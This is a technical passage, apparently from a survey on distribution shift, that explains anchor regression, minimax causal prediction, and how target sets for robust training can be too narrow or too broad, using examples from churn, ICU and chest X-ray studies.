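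Suppose the anchor simply names the domain. For a linear predictor with weights $b$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean of the prediction error $Y - X^\top b$ in domain $e$, let $\sigma_e^2(b)$ be its variance there, and let $w_e$ be the domain's share of the training data. Anchor regression solves

$$\min_b \; \sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) \;+\; \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2$$

The strength parameter $\gamma$ determines how heavily the method penalizes a predictor that is systematically too high in some domains and too low in others. At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 0$, the method ignores differences in the domains' average errors. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. That limit gives the causal weights if, among other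 conditions, the anchor affects the label only through the features.

An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues has one feature, a hidden variable $H$ that affects both feature and label, and an anchor $A$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal weight is 1. Least squares gives 1.67 because a high $X$ also suggests a high $H$. The prediction error is

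$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

and the anchor objective is $1 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + \gamma(1-b)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^\gamma = 1 + \frac{2}{2+\gamma}$$

The 1 is the causal effect. The fraction is the additional weight $X$ gets as a proxy for $H$. It shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, in the same way that the weight in Zuo and Wang's model shrinks as $D^2$ grows.

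Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the worst-case mean squared error over a set of shifts. In the example, a shift replaces $A$ with a constant $t$, and the set contains every $t$ between $-\sqrt{\gamma}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

| $\gamma$ | Equivalent method | Weight on $X$ | Largest shift in the set | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1.8$ | Error at $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
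| 0 | Least squares after removing the anchor's effect | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 | Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 1 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | None | 1.29 | 2.24 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| ∞ | Instrumental variables | 1 | Unlimited | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ordinary least squares already gives some protection against shifts, because the training data contain shifts of size 1. The causal weight has the same error at every shift, but at $t = 1.8$ both ordinary least squares and the $\gamma = 5$ predictor have lower error.

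For the general case, let $v$ be a vector of shifts to the features, the label and the hidden variables, and let the matrix $M$ describe how the anchor moved each of them in training. The set is

$$C^\gamma = \big\{\,v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top \big\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the bound holds in every direction, so the shift in any direction can be at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the typical (root-mean-square) shift in that direction in the training data. If the training domains did not differ in some direction, anchor regression gives no protection against shifts there at any value of $\gamma$.

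The single parameter $\gamma$ enlarges the set in all its directions at once, which can lower accuracy unnecessarily. In an example from Londschien's *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026), 90% of the training data come from domains shifted by 1 along one axis, and 10% come from domains shifted by 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 on both axes, so covering the rare shift requires $\gamma = 10$. The set then also includes shifts of 3 along the first axis, where no training domain moved by more than 1, and guarding against them makes the predictor less accurate in common domains. Londschien instead averages the squared mean errors over only the worst-affected fraction of domains. With that fraction at 10%, $\gamma = 1$ covers the rare shift.

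Econometricians had long measured causal effects with K-class estimators, which have the same algebraic form. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, proved that these too are robust to bounded interventions. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied anchor regression and a version based on decision trees to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. For example, they expect the relation between blood-pressure drugs and death to vary. Doctors give these drugs to severely ill patients, so the drugs predict death, but how strongly they do so depends on treatment policy. The anchor methods improved predictions for unseen databases, especially those least like the training data.

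Choosing $\gamma$ still requires predicting how large future shifts will be. If the features, label and anchor are jointly Gaussian and future domains vary as the training domains did, Rothenhäusler and colleagues' results imply that $\gamma = 3.84$ gives the lowest 95th-percentile error across domains. Cross-validation, which picks the value with the lowest average error on held-out training data, can choose a much smaller $\gamma$ because that error doesn't measure how well a predictor handles shifts larger than those in the data. When Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, with each day as a domain, cross-validation chose $\gamma = 1$ every time, which is ordinary least squares.

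### When the causal predictor is minimax

The causal weight is the limit for unlimited shifts, but some limited sets also make it minimax. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study labels of the form

$$Y = f(X) + \xi$$

where $f$ is the causal function and $\xi$, which has mean zero, combines noise with hidden variables that may also affect $X$. Their target sets consist of interventions, which change how the features arise but leave $f$ and $\xi$ alone. The causal predictor's error is therefore $\xi$ in every domain, and its risk is always the variance of $\xi$.

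Their first result is that $f$ is minimax if the set contains even one intervention that makes the features independent of the hidden variables. In that domain the features carry no information about $\xi$, so no predictor can do better than $f$, and $f$ does equally well in every other domain. Even a small intervention is enough. In the anchor example, the minimax weight is 1 if the set includes one domain in which an experimenter assigns $X$ at random, even if the assigned values barely vary. In Zuo and Wang's model, if the set includes a domain where a broken instrument fills $X$ with unrelated noise, the minimax predictor uses $C_2$ alone.

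The second result is that, for linear predictors, $f$ is the only minimax predictor if the interventions can create unlimited variation in every direction of the feature space. Bounded shifts that leave the hidden link in place, such as those in the anchor table, meet neither condition, so a predictor that keeps some of the noncausal weight can do better than $f$.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than that of $f$, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of $f$ is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ in any domain of the set. The bound can be loose. In the anchor example it is 20, but the actual difference for $\gamma = 5$ never exceeds 0.57 within its set. The bound is most informative when $\xi$ is small, because the minimax predictor must then be close to the causal one.

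These results do not cover shifts in the hidden variables. If the mean of $H$ moves by $t$ in the anchor example, the causal weight has an error of $5 + 4t^2$, compared with $3.22 + 1.78t^2$ for ordinary least squares. The causal weight is worse at every $t$, including zero, so choosing it for safety would not protect against this shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar case, where the causal weight does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size.

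### Misjudging the size of the shift

A developer rarely knows $D$ exactly. In Zuo and Wang's model, if the developer plans for $D$ and the actual shift is $d$, the error exceeds the best achievable one by

$$(2+d^2)\left(\frac{1}{2+D^2}-\frac{1}{2+d^2}\right)^2$$

Planning for no shift when the actual shift is 4 adds 3.56 to the error, relative to planning for the actual shift, while planning for 4 when there is no shift adds 0.40. Understating the shift can add error without limit, but overstating it can never add more than 0.5 in this model, since the predictor is at worst about as bad as one without $X$.

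Christiansen and colleagues prove a more general version of this asymmetry. The minimax predictor for an assumed set of interventions has no higher worst-case risk than the causal predictor if the actual interventions all lie inside that set, but it can do worse if some lie outside. A modest underestimate of the shift may still be harmless. In the proxy model, a predictor planned for a shift of $D$ beats $C_2$ alone until $d^2$ exceeds $2 + 2D^2$, so one planned for a shift of 2 keeps its advantage up to a shift of 3.16.

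Li and colleagues analyze misjudged shifts for Wasserstein balls. Their measure is a decision's excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss in deployment exceeds the lowest achievable there. They prove that, with high probability, the excess loss after training on a ball of radius $r$ is at most

$$L\cdot(\text{distance from the deployment distribution to the ball}) + \Lambda_r + \text{terms that do not depend on } r$$

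Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and $\Lambda_r$ is the extra loss the training-optimal decision would incur under the worst distribution in the ball. Enlarging the ball reduces the first term until the ball contains the deployment distribution. After that, a larger radius only increases $\Lambda_r$.

Li and colleagues compare this approach with robust satisficing, where the developer specifies a tolerable loss instead of a radius. The method limits how quickly the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. They assume that the developer knows the direction of the shift but guesses its size, and they set up both methods from the same guess. If the guess is far too small, robust satisficing has the lower bound, apart from sampling error. If the guess is right or too large, the ball contains the deployment distribution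 but has the larger penalty, so either bound could be lower. These results concern upper bounds, so the actual losses may be ordered differently.

Their simulations show that overstating a shift can be expensive. In one, ten stores order stock before demand rises by more than the training data suggest, and they can place emergency orders later at 30 per unit. When the assumed rise was too small, both robust methods generally led to lower total costs than ordinary training. When it was too large and advance stock cost only 5 per unit, training on the Wasserstein ball led the stores to order far too much, and their total costs were substantially higher than with ordinary training. The gap shrank as advance stock became more expensive, because the stores then ordered less of it.

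## When the set is too narrow

If a target set leaves out a shift, neither training nor testing will reveal the omission. Suppose a developer expects color to agree with the label with probability $p$ between 0.80 and 0.95. The minimax predictor for that range uses color, and its log loss never exceeds 0.415 within the range. In a test domain at $p = 0.85$, it scores 0.361, against 0.562 for a predictor that ignores color, so the test supports using color. If $p$ then turns out to be 0.1 in deployment, the log loss is 1.17, which is worse than the 0.693 from always giving each label a probability of one half.

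Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set the developer assumed and $\mathcal{Q}^*$ the distributions that can really occur. If $\mathcal{Q}^*$ contains all of $\mathcal{Q}$ and more, then for every predictor $f$

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) \le R_{\mathcal{Q}^*}(f)$$

because adding distributions can't lower a maximum. A guarantee over the assumed set is therefore exact at best and otherwise too optimistic. Test domains can expose the gap only if they lie outside the assumed set, and developers tend to choose their test data with the same expectations that shaped the set.

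### A promotion missing from the training data

The online retailer that Duan and colleagues studied trained its model only on customers from before its "buy one, get two free" promotion because it didn't yet have complete outcomes for later customers. The model's 368 features covered each new customer's first 30 days, but the company needed a year to observe whether a customer came back. When it built the model in September 2013, it had complete outcomes only for customers who had joined by September 2012, the month before the promotion launched. The training data contained none of the promotion's effects, although the promotion had launched eleven months earlier.

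After the promotion launched, large email discounts went from a sign that a customer would leave to a sign that they would stay. Duan and colleagues detected this reversal by training one model on customers from before the promotion and another on customers from after it. They then compared the models' SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. The discount feature was among the ten most influential.

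XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, also did worse. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a departing customer above a loyal one, fell by 0.050, from 0.736 to 0.686, while the neural network's fell by 0.053. The similar drops suggest that the cause lay in the data and not in one kind of model. They don't show how much of the damage came from the discount feature, since the mix of customers changed too. In a month-by-month test, the ordinary network scored 0.733 on customers from September 2013 and 0.631 on those from October. Both groups arrived long after the launch, so something else, perhaps the season, probably contributed.

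Before the promotion, a developer who held out a random fifth of the customers would have found the discount feature useful. Splitting the data by month would not have helped much, since every month came before the launch. Group DRO, which trains a model to handle any mixture of the training domains, has the same limitation because no earlier customer was offered more than 20% off.

The results fit this explanation. Six published methods for domain generalization raised the average AUROC over six months from 0.659 to at most 0.670, which was group DRO's score. Duan and colleagues' own robust method reached 0.689. It also trains on artificial customers, whose features differ from those of real customers and on whom models from different training domains disagree. This widens the target set, but models trained only on earlier customers may not disagree about the kinds of customers who appear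 later. Duan and colleagues warn that performance can still degrade when the real shift exceeds the range inferred from the training domains.

They recommend stress tests that change the label rule as well as the mix of customers. A retailer could, for example, simulate data in which large discounts keep customers from leaving. To measure how severe a simulated shift is, they suggest training a simple classifier to tell the original data from the altered data. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two datasets is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess to 2 when it is always right. However, if the classifier sees only inputs, a test set with the same customers and reversed outcomes has a distance of zero from the original data, even though the model could perform very badly on it.

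### Groups that miss the attribute

A poor choice of groups can keep examples that contradict a misleading correlation out of the target set, even when the training data contain them. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a binary attribute $S$ that has no real bearing on the label $Y$. The developer divides the training data into two equal groups, and in each group half the examples have $S = 1$.

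| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=0$ | 50% | 0% |
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=1$ | 100% | 50% |

Examples that contradict the link between $S$ and $Y$ exist in both groups. But group DRO can only raise or lower the weight of a whole group. In a mixture that draws a fraction $q$ from group 1,

$$\Pr(Y{=}1\mid S{=}1)-\Pr(Y{=}1\mid S{=}0) = (0.5+0.5q)-0.5q = 0.5$$

The $q$ cancels, so no mixture weakens the link between $S$ and $Y$. A classifier that copies $S$ is right 75% of the time in each group and in every mixture of them, but only half the time on data where $S$ and $Y$ are independent.

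The paper showed the same problem on CelebA's blond-hair task. With the usual four groups of hair color and gender, group DRO classified 86.1% of the worst group correctly, compared with 40.1% for ERM. The experimenters then rearranged the same training pictures into two groups, one without blond men and the other without blond women. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups fell to 42.9%, or 46.0% with a different training algorithm.

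That division was deliberately adversarial, but an ordinary one caused a similar problem. Tweets in one dataset were labeled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and a classifier assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of about 56% when the groups combined variety with label, but only about 36% when they used variety alone, close to ERM's 34.3%. With eight groups produced by automatically clustering the text, group DRO did not clearly improve on ERM.

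The paper's remedy, group-conditional DRO, also lets the weights of individual examples vary within each group, up to a limit, so the target set includes distributions in which the exceptions inside a group become common. With the two bad CelebA groups, it reached 82.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, while its average accuracy fell to 89.3% from about 96%. On the tweets grouped by variety of English, it reached 48.4%. These gains depended on some knowledge of the right groups, because the experimenters chose among trained models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data with the correct groups, which a developer who has never thought of the relevant attribute couldn't do.

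### Benchmarks as target sets

Researchers rarely know where others will deploy their methods, so they compare methods on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed training and test domains. The test domains are then the target set. If they all preserve a misleading link, methods that use the link will score better.

Many popular benchmarks were not built to break such links. *Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the standard image benchmarks as varying the inputs while keeping the relation between image and label constant. In one of them, PACS, models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches. Duan and colleagues add that the designers of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite of image datasets, and of TableShift, a suite for tabular data, made sure that features with a stable relation to the label exist. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023)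 treats a small change in the relation between input and label as a merit, since it lets a benchmark measure how well methods handle new kinds of images. The design is sensible for that purpose, but success on such a benchmark is little evidence of how a method would handle a reversed discount.

*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift in benchmarks. In a diversity shift, the new domain has features that the training domains lack, as sketches do. In a correlation shift, familiar features relate differently to the label, as in Colored MNIST. Most earlier datasets mainly contained diversity shift. *Spawrious* similarly criticizes a benchmark of satellite images in which African and non-African regions have different label frequencies. The test images come from later years, so they test robustness to changes over time but not to a reversal of the regional pattern.

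### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers have taken benchmark results as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on data from the training distribution with their accuracy on data from other distributions. The two were strongly and positively correlated on satellite images, wildlife photographs, a synthetic task, and variants of two standard image datasets.

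The name refers to a straight line that appears after a transformation. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds for a collection of models if there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$ in the collection,

$$\big|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy of } f) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{out-of-distribution accuracy of } f)\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

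with $a$ positive. If a spurious feature raised accuracy in training and lowered it elsewhere, one would expect the models that used it most to break this pattern.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that the benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would make spurious features harmful, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on such features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that for a benchmark to qualify, the noncausal correlation outside the training distribution must either reverse or become sufficiently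 weak relative to the noise.

The shape-and-color example shows why either change can be enough. Suppose each model follows color with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise follows shape, which is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy in a domain with parameter $p$ is

$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,0.75 = 0.75 + \lambda\,(p-0.75)$$

| Domain | Accuracy, shape only ($\lambda=0$) | Accuracy, mixed ($\lambda=0.5$) | Accuracy, color only ($\lambda=1$) |
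|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $p=0.9$ | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Test, $p=0.8$ | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Test, $p=0.6$ | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Test, $p=0.1$ | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

At $p = 0.8$, the link between color and label is weaker than in training, but the models' ranking stays the same. A researcher who tested only there would conclude that relying on color helps generalization. The ranking reverses once $p$ drops below 0.75, even though color still agrees with the label more often than not at $p = 0.6$. With accuracy as the performance measure, 0.75 is the threshold below which color becomes spurious under the reliance version of the definition. For these models, accuracy on the line means that color is not spurious relative to the benchmark.

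The inference is less secure when models also differ in general skill. Suppose one model follows color a fifth of the time and otherwise reads shape with 60% accuracy, while a second follows color two fifths of the time and otherwise reads shape with 75% accuracy. The second model scores higher both in training (81% against 66%) and at $p = 0.6$ (69% against 60%), so the trend across the two models is positive. Yet the second model would score 75% at $p = 0.6$ if it ignored color. A positive trend can therefore hide a harmful feature even in a domain where the harm could be detected, so the choice of models matters as well as the choice of data.

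Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line and only a few were well specified. Colored MNIST with a test domain at $p = 0.1$ is well specified by construction. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite of data from real applications. The researchers also found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million comments from news sites. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions that changed how the data arose, such as a pandemic. The retailer's promotion is another example.

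### Searching for examples that averages hide

A test set can contain examples that break a link and still show accuracy on the line, if other examples outweigh them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such examples. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains.
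2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from those domains.
3. Record which examples in the out-of-distribution test set each model classifies correctly.
4. Choose a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in step 2.

Checking every subset would take too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It uses some models to choose the subset and different ones to measure the final correlation.

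The chest X-ray results are the most striking. Models trained on four collections classified images from a fifth as normal or abnormal. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. If we ignore the transformation of the accuracies, overall out-of-distribution accuracy can rise with in-distribution accuracy only if it rises more than three times as steeply on the other 16,433 images as it falls on the subset.

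The table gives the largest subset found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Size of test set | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from several collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
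| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In PACS, the correlation was 0.81 for the full set of sketches and already negligible with 60% of them selected. The method doesn't find a large reversal in every dataset, which makes the X-ray result more informative.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the reversal. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficult or mislabeled images alone don't explain the reversal. Correlating the models' ranks, which reduces the effect of outliers, gave similar results. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the X-ray subset using some families of network and tested it on others, the strength of the correlation changed but the conclusion did not.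 Choosing the images least similar to the training data did not produce comparable reversals, which fits the idea that the relation between features and labels had changed.

Large vision-language models, used without further training, showed positive correlations even on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on the benchmark's training domains, so the training and test domains may both have been new to them, or they may have seen both on the internet. A subset that exposes a misleading link in one training distribution may not expose one in another.

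### Whether a subset found by search counts

A critic could reply that no hospital will receive exactly those 55,000 X-rays. The search picks images because the models that are better on average do worse on them, so finding a negative correlation may be weak evidence about deployment.

The shape-and-color example strongly supports this objection. In a test set drawn from the training distribution, at $p = 0.9$, only color is right in 22.5% of the images and only shape is right in 7.5%. If we delete a little more than 15% of the images, all of them cases where only color is right, shape is right more often than color in the remainder, so the models that rely most on color do worst there. The trend is therefore reversed on nearly 85% of an unshifted test set. New models would show the same reversal, because they face the same choice between shape and color, and random subsets would still show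 a positive trend. OODSelect's main controls therefore rule out chance, but neither they nor the size of the subset shows that a deployment will resemble the subset.

The search does show that models gain accuracy on some images at the expense of others, and that different models make the same trade-off. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on who gets the less accurate predictions. Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest region. Such a model could plausibly be used at a clinic that specializes in pleural disease, and a general hospital may also owe pleural patients a reliable diagnosis. Either is a reason to add these patients to the target set.

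The description of the subset is still incomplete. One category of pleural condition made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full test set, and a clinic couldn't use so small a difference to judge whether its own patients resemble the subset. For photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but judged the approach inconsistent. The answers included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, whose test set consists of sketches. They also note that some predictive features may be imperceptible to people. Until someone can say what the images have in common, a subset is better used as a starting point for investigation than as a member of the target set.

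Salaudeen and colleagues answer a related objection, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate. They point to associations between occupation and gender, which may appear in both training and test data because they are common in the world. A recommendation system that relies on these associations can score well on average while failing the people who don't fit them. As with the filter for abusive posts, whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on whether the target set includes each affected group or only the population as a whole.

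### Benchmarks that favor different methods

If each benchmark is a set of target distributions, the best method should sometimes differ between benchmarks, and it does. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* observes that methods that use group information or match statistics across domains do better on Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where a simple misleading signal changes strongly. This advantage can vanish on DomainBed's other datasets, which have subtler shifts in many features at once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that well-tuned ERM matches specialized methods is therefore compatible with group DRO's large gain on CelebA.

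Clinical data show the same dependence on the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and found that specialized methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance when it flipped in the test data. This left the specialized methods more room to improve on ERM, but they still did far worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

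The amount of training data matters too. In a version of Colored MNIST from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a method that discourages the use of color reached 74.5% accuracy out of distribution with 500 training images, compared with 69.0% for ERM. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.5% and 90.0%.

The published methods rank in nearly opposite order on Duan and colleagues' two tasks. The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care in one region of the United States using data from the other three. Duan and colleagues expected the regions to differ mainly in their mix of patients.

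| Method | Average AUROC, customer churn | Average AUROC, deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| MLDG (rehearses shifts between training domains) | 0.669 | 0.870 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 0.667 | 0.883 |
| MetaReg (learns a penalty that helps across domains) | 0.663 | 0.893 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.662 | 0.881 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of training examples) | 0.660 | 0.881 |

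Of the six specialized methods, Group DRO did best at predicting churn and worst at predicting deaths in intensive care, though the churn scores are so close that their order may be due to chance. Stanford HAI warns that averaging results across datasets can hide such differences. MetaReg has the best average over these two tasks, mostly because of its lead on the intensive care task. A retailer who chose MetaReg for its average would be relying on a test in which the relationship between discounts and churn never changed.

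## When the set is too broad

A developer can also choose a set that is too broad. Suppose color will agree with the label at least 80% of the time in every future domain, but the developer plans for agreement rates from 10% to 95%. The minimax predictor for that range ignores color and is 75% accurate in every domain, although following color would have given between 80% and 95%.

Every domain that actually occurs lies inside the assumed set, so the guarantee over that set still holds. The developer gets the promised performance but misses a better predictor. Ordinary testing reveals this loss, unlike the loss from a set that is too narrow. On held-out data at $p = 0.9$, the developer would see 75% accuracy for the model chosen for the broad set and 90% for the other. The test can't show whether giving up those 15 points protects against any domain that will actually occur.

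### If every relation can change, no feature is worth using

Widening the set eventually makes every feature spurious. Suppose the developer fixes the label frequencies $\pi(y)$ but lets the relation between inputs and label change without limit. The set then contains a domain where the two are independent:

$$D_0(x,y) = P(x)\,\pi(y)$$

In $D_0$ the inputs carry no information, so the best predictor under log loss gives each label its overall frequency. For every predictor $f$, therefore,

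$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) \;\ge\; R_{D_0}(f) \;\ge\; -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y)$$

A predictor that ignores the input and always predicts the label frequencies has exactly this loss in every domain, because the frequencies never change. No predictor has a lower worst-case loss. With two equally common labels, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The same argument works for squared error if the constant prediction is the mean label, and for accuracy if it is the most common label.

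The proof uses only one member of the set, $D_0$. A developer who lists a thousand plausible domains with the same label frequencies, then adds $D_0$ to be safe, therefore gets the same constant predictor as one who allows every possible relation. Under the exclusion version of the definition, the cow's shape is then as spurious as the grass, and the developer can keep a feature only by leaving $D_0$ out.

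### How a distance ball becomes too broad

Few developers would add $D_0$ on purpose, but a distance ball can contain something like it without anyone noticing. In the shape-and-color example with $p = 0.9$ in training, the $\chi^2$ divergence to the domain with parameter $p$ is $(0.9-p)^2/0.09$. A ball that reaches Colored MNIST's test domain, at $p = 0.1$, needs a radius of 7.11. At a radius of only 2.11, the ball already contains this distribution:

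| Which features match the label | Share in training | Share in the shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 67.5% | 15% |
| Color only | 22.5% | 35% |
| Shape only | 7.5% | 35% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 15% |

In the shifted distribution, shape and color don't help predict the label even together, because each is right half the time whether or not they agree. For any radius of 2.11 or more, the minimax predictor under log loss therefore gives each label a probability of 50% for every image. Its loss is 0.693, whereas shape alone would have given 0.562 in every domain the developer meant to cover. The divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, not whether any real process would change them that way.

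Wasserstein balls have a similar problem. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that developers usually fix the cost of moving an outcome before looking at the data. If that cost matches the real uncertainty poorly, the ball needs a large radius to contain the true distribution. It then also includes many implausible distributions, so the resulting decisions guard against events that the data give no reason to expect.

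Zhou and colleagues' remedy starts with a model that predicts a whole distribution of outcomes, such as the number of power outages. For each case in a held-out dataset, they compute the probability that the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one observed. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the model's predictions are too low. The researchers turn this pattern into a correction and apply it to every distribution in the ball, which moves the ball's center and changes its shape. In simulations and a power-outage application, this led to better decisions than standard Wasserstein balls did, even when the standard method also retrained the model. The correction reflects only errors that appear in the held-out data, so developers can't use it to decide which unseen shifts to include.

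Duan and colleagues also replace the single ball with a set that has two limits, one on how far the inputs can shift and another on how far the relation between inputs and label can shift. A developer can then allow large changes in the mix of customers without allowing equally large changes in how discounts relate to the label.

Robust training can also look more successful than it is when judged by the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 kinds of model and training method on 15 tabular tasks. Methods designed for robustness to domain shifts could shrink this gap, but doing so reduced in-distribution accuracy. No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines.

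### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

A common way to prepare for a very broad set of target distributions is to predict the label only from its causes, because the causal predictor is minimax when the other mechanisms can change arbitrarily. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether this helps in practice on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. In each task, the test domain differs from the training domains, for example by region or type of hospital admission.

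For each task, they consulted published research and sorted the features by their relation to the label:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- An arguably causal feature is either causal by that standard, or affects the label but may also be affected by it, or plausibly affects it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label.

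For diabetes, four of the 25 features counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set had 17 features, including obesity and diet, which influence diabetes but also change after a diagnosis. Six features were anti-causal, among them high blood pressure and heart disease.

The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the best accuracy both in and out of distribution, within statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those using only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common label, so in practice they came close to the constant predictor derived above.

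Adding the anti-causal features to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. This is the most surprising part of the result, because the anti-causal features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training domains and, in two of the tasks, did extremely badly in the test domain.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Some subsets significantly outperformed the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature for the skill the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support keeping only causal features.

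They suggest, as a partial explanation, that if the domains are reweightings of one another, the classifier that is best in one is best in all. This holds when the weights depend only on the inputs. The domains of Colored MNIST are also reweightings of one another, but their weights depend on the label too, so the classifier that is best in training fails in the test domain.

### An explanation from hidden causes

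Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute these results to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable $U$ affects both the features and the label. A state's economic policy, for example, may influence both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. In domain $D$, the relation between the recorded features and the label is an average over $U$:

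$$D(y\mid x) = \sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,D(u\mid x)$$

If economic policy differs between states, $D(u\mid x)$ changes, and so does the relation between income and food stamps, even when the rule $P(y\mid x,u)$ is the same everywhere. A predictor that uses only the recorded causes is then unstable, although every causal mechanism behind the label has stayed the same. A noncausal feature that carries information about $U$ can reduce the instability, as the proxy did in Zuo and Wang's model when the mean of the hidden cause changed.

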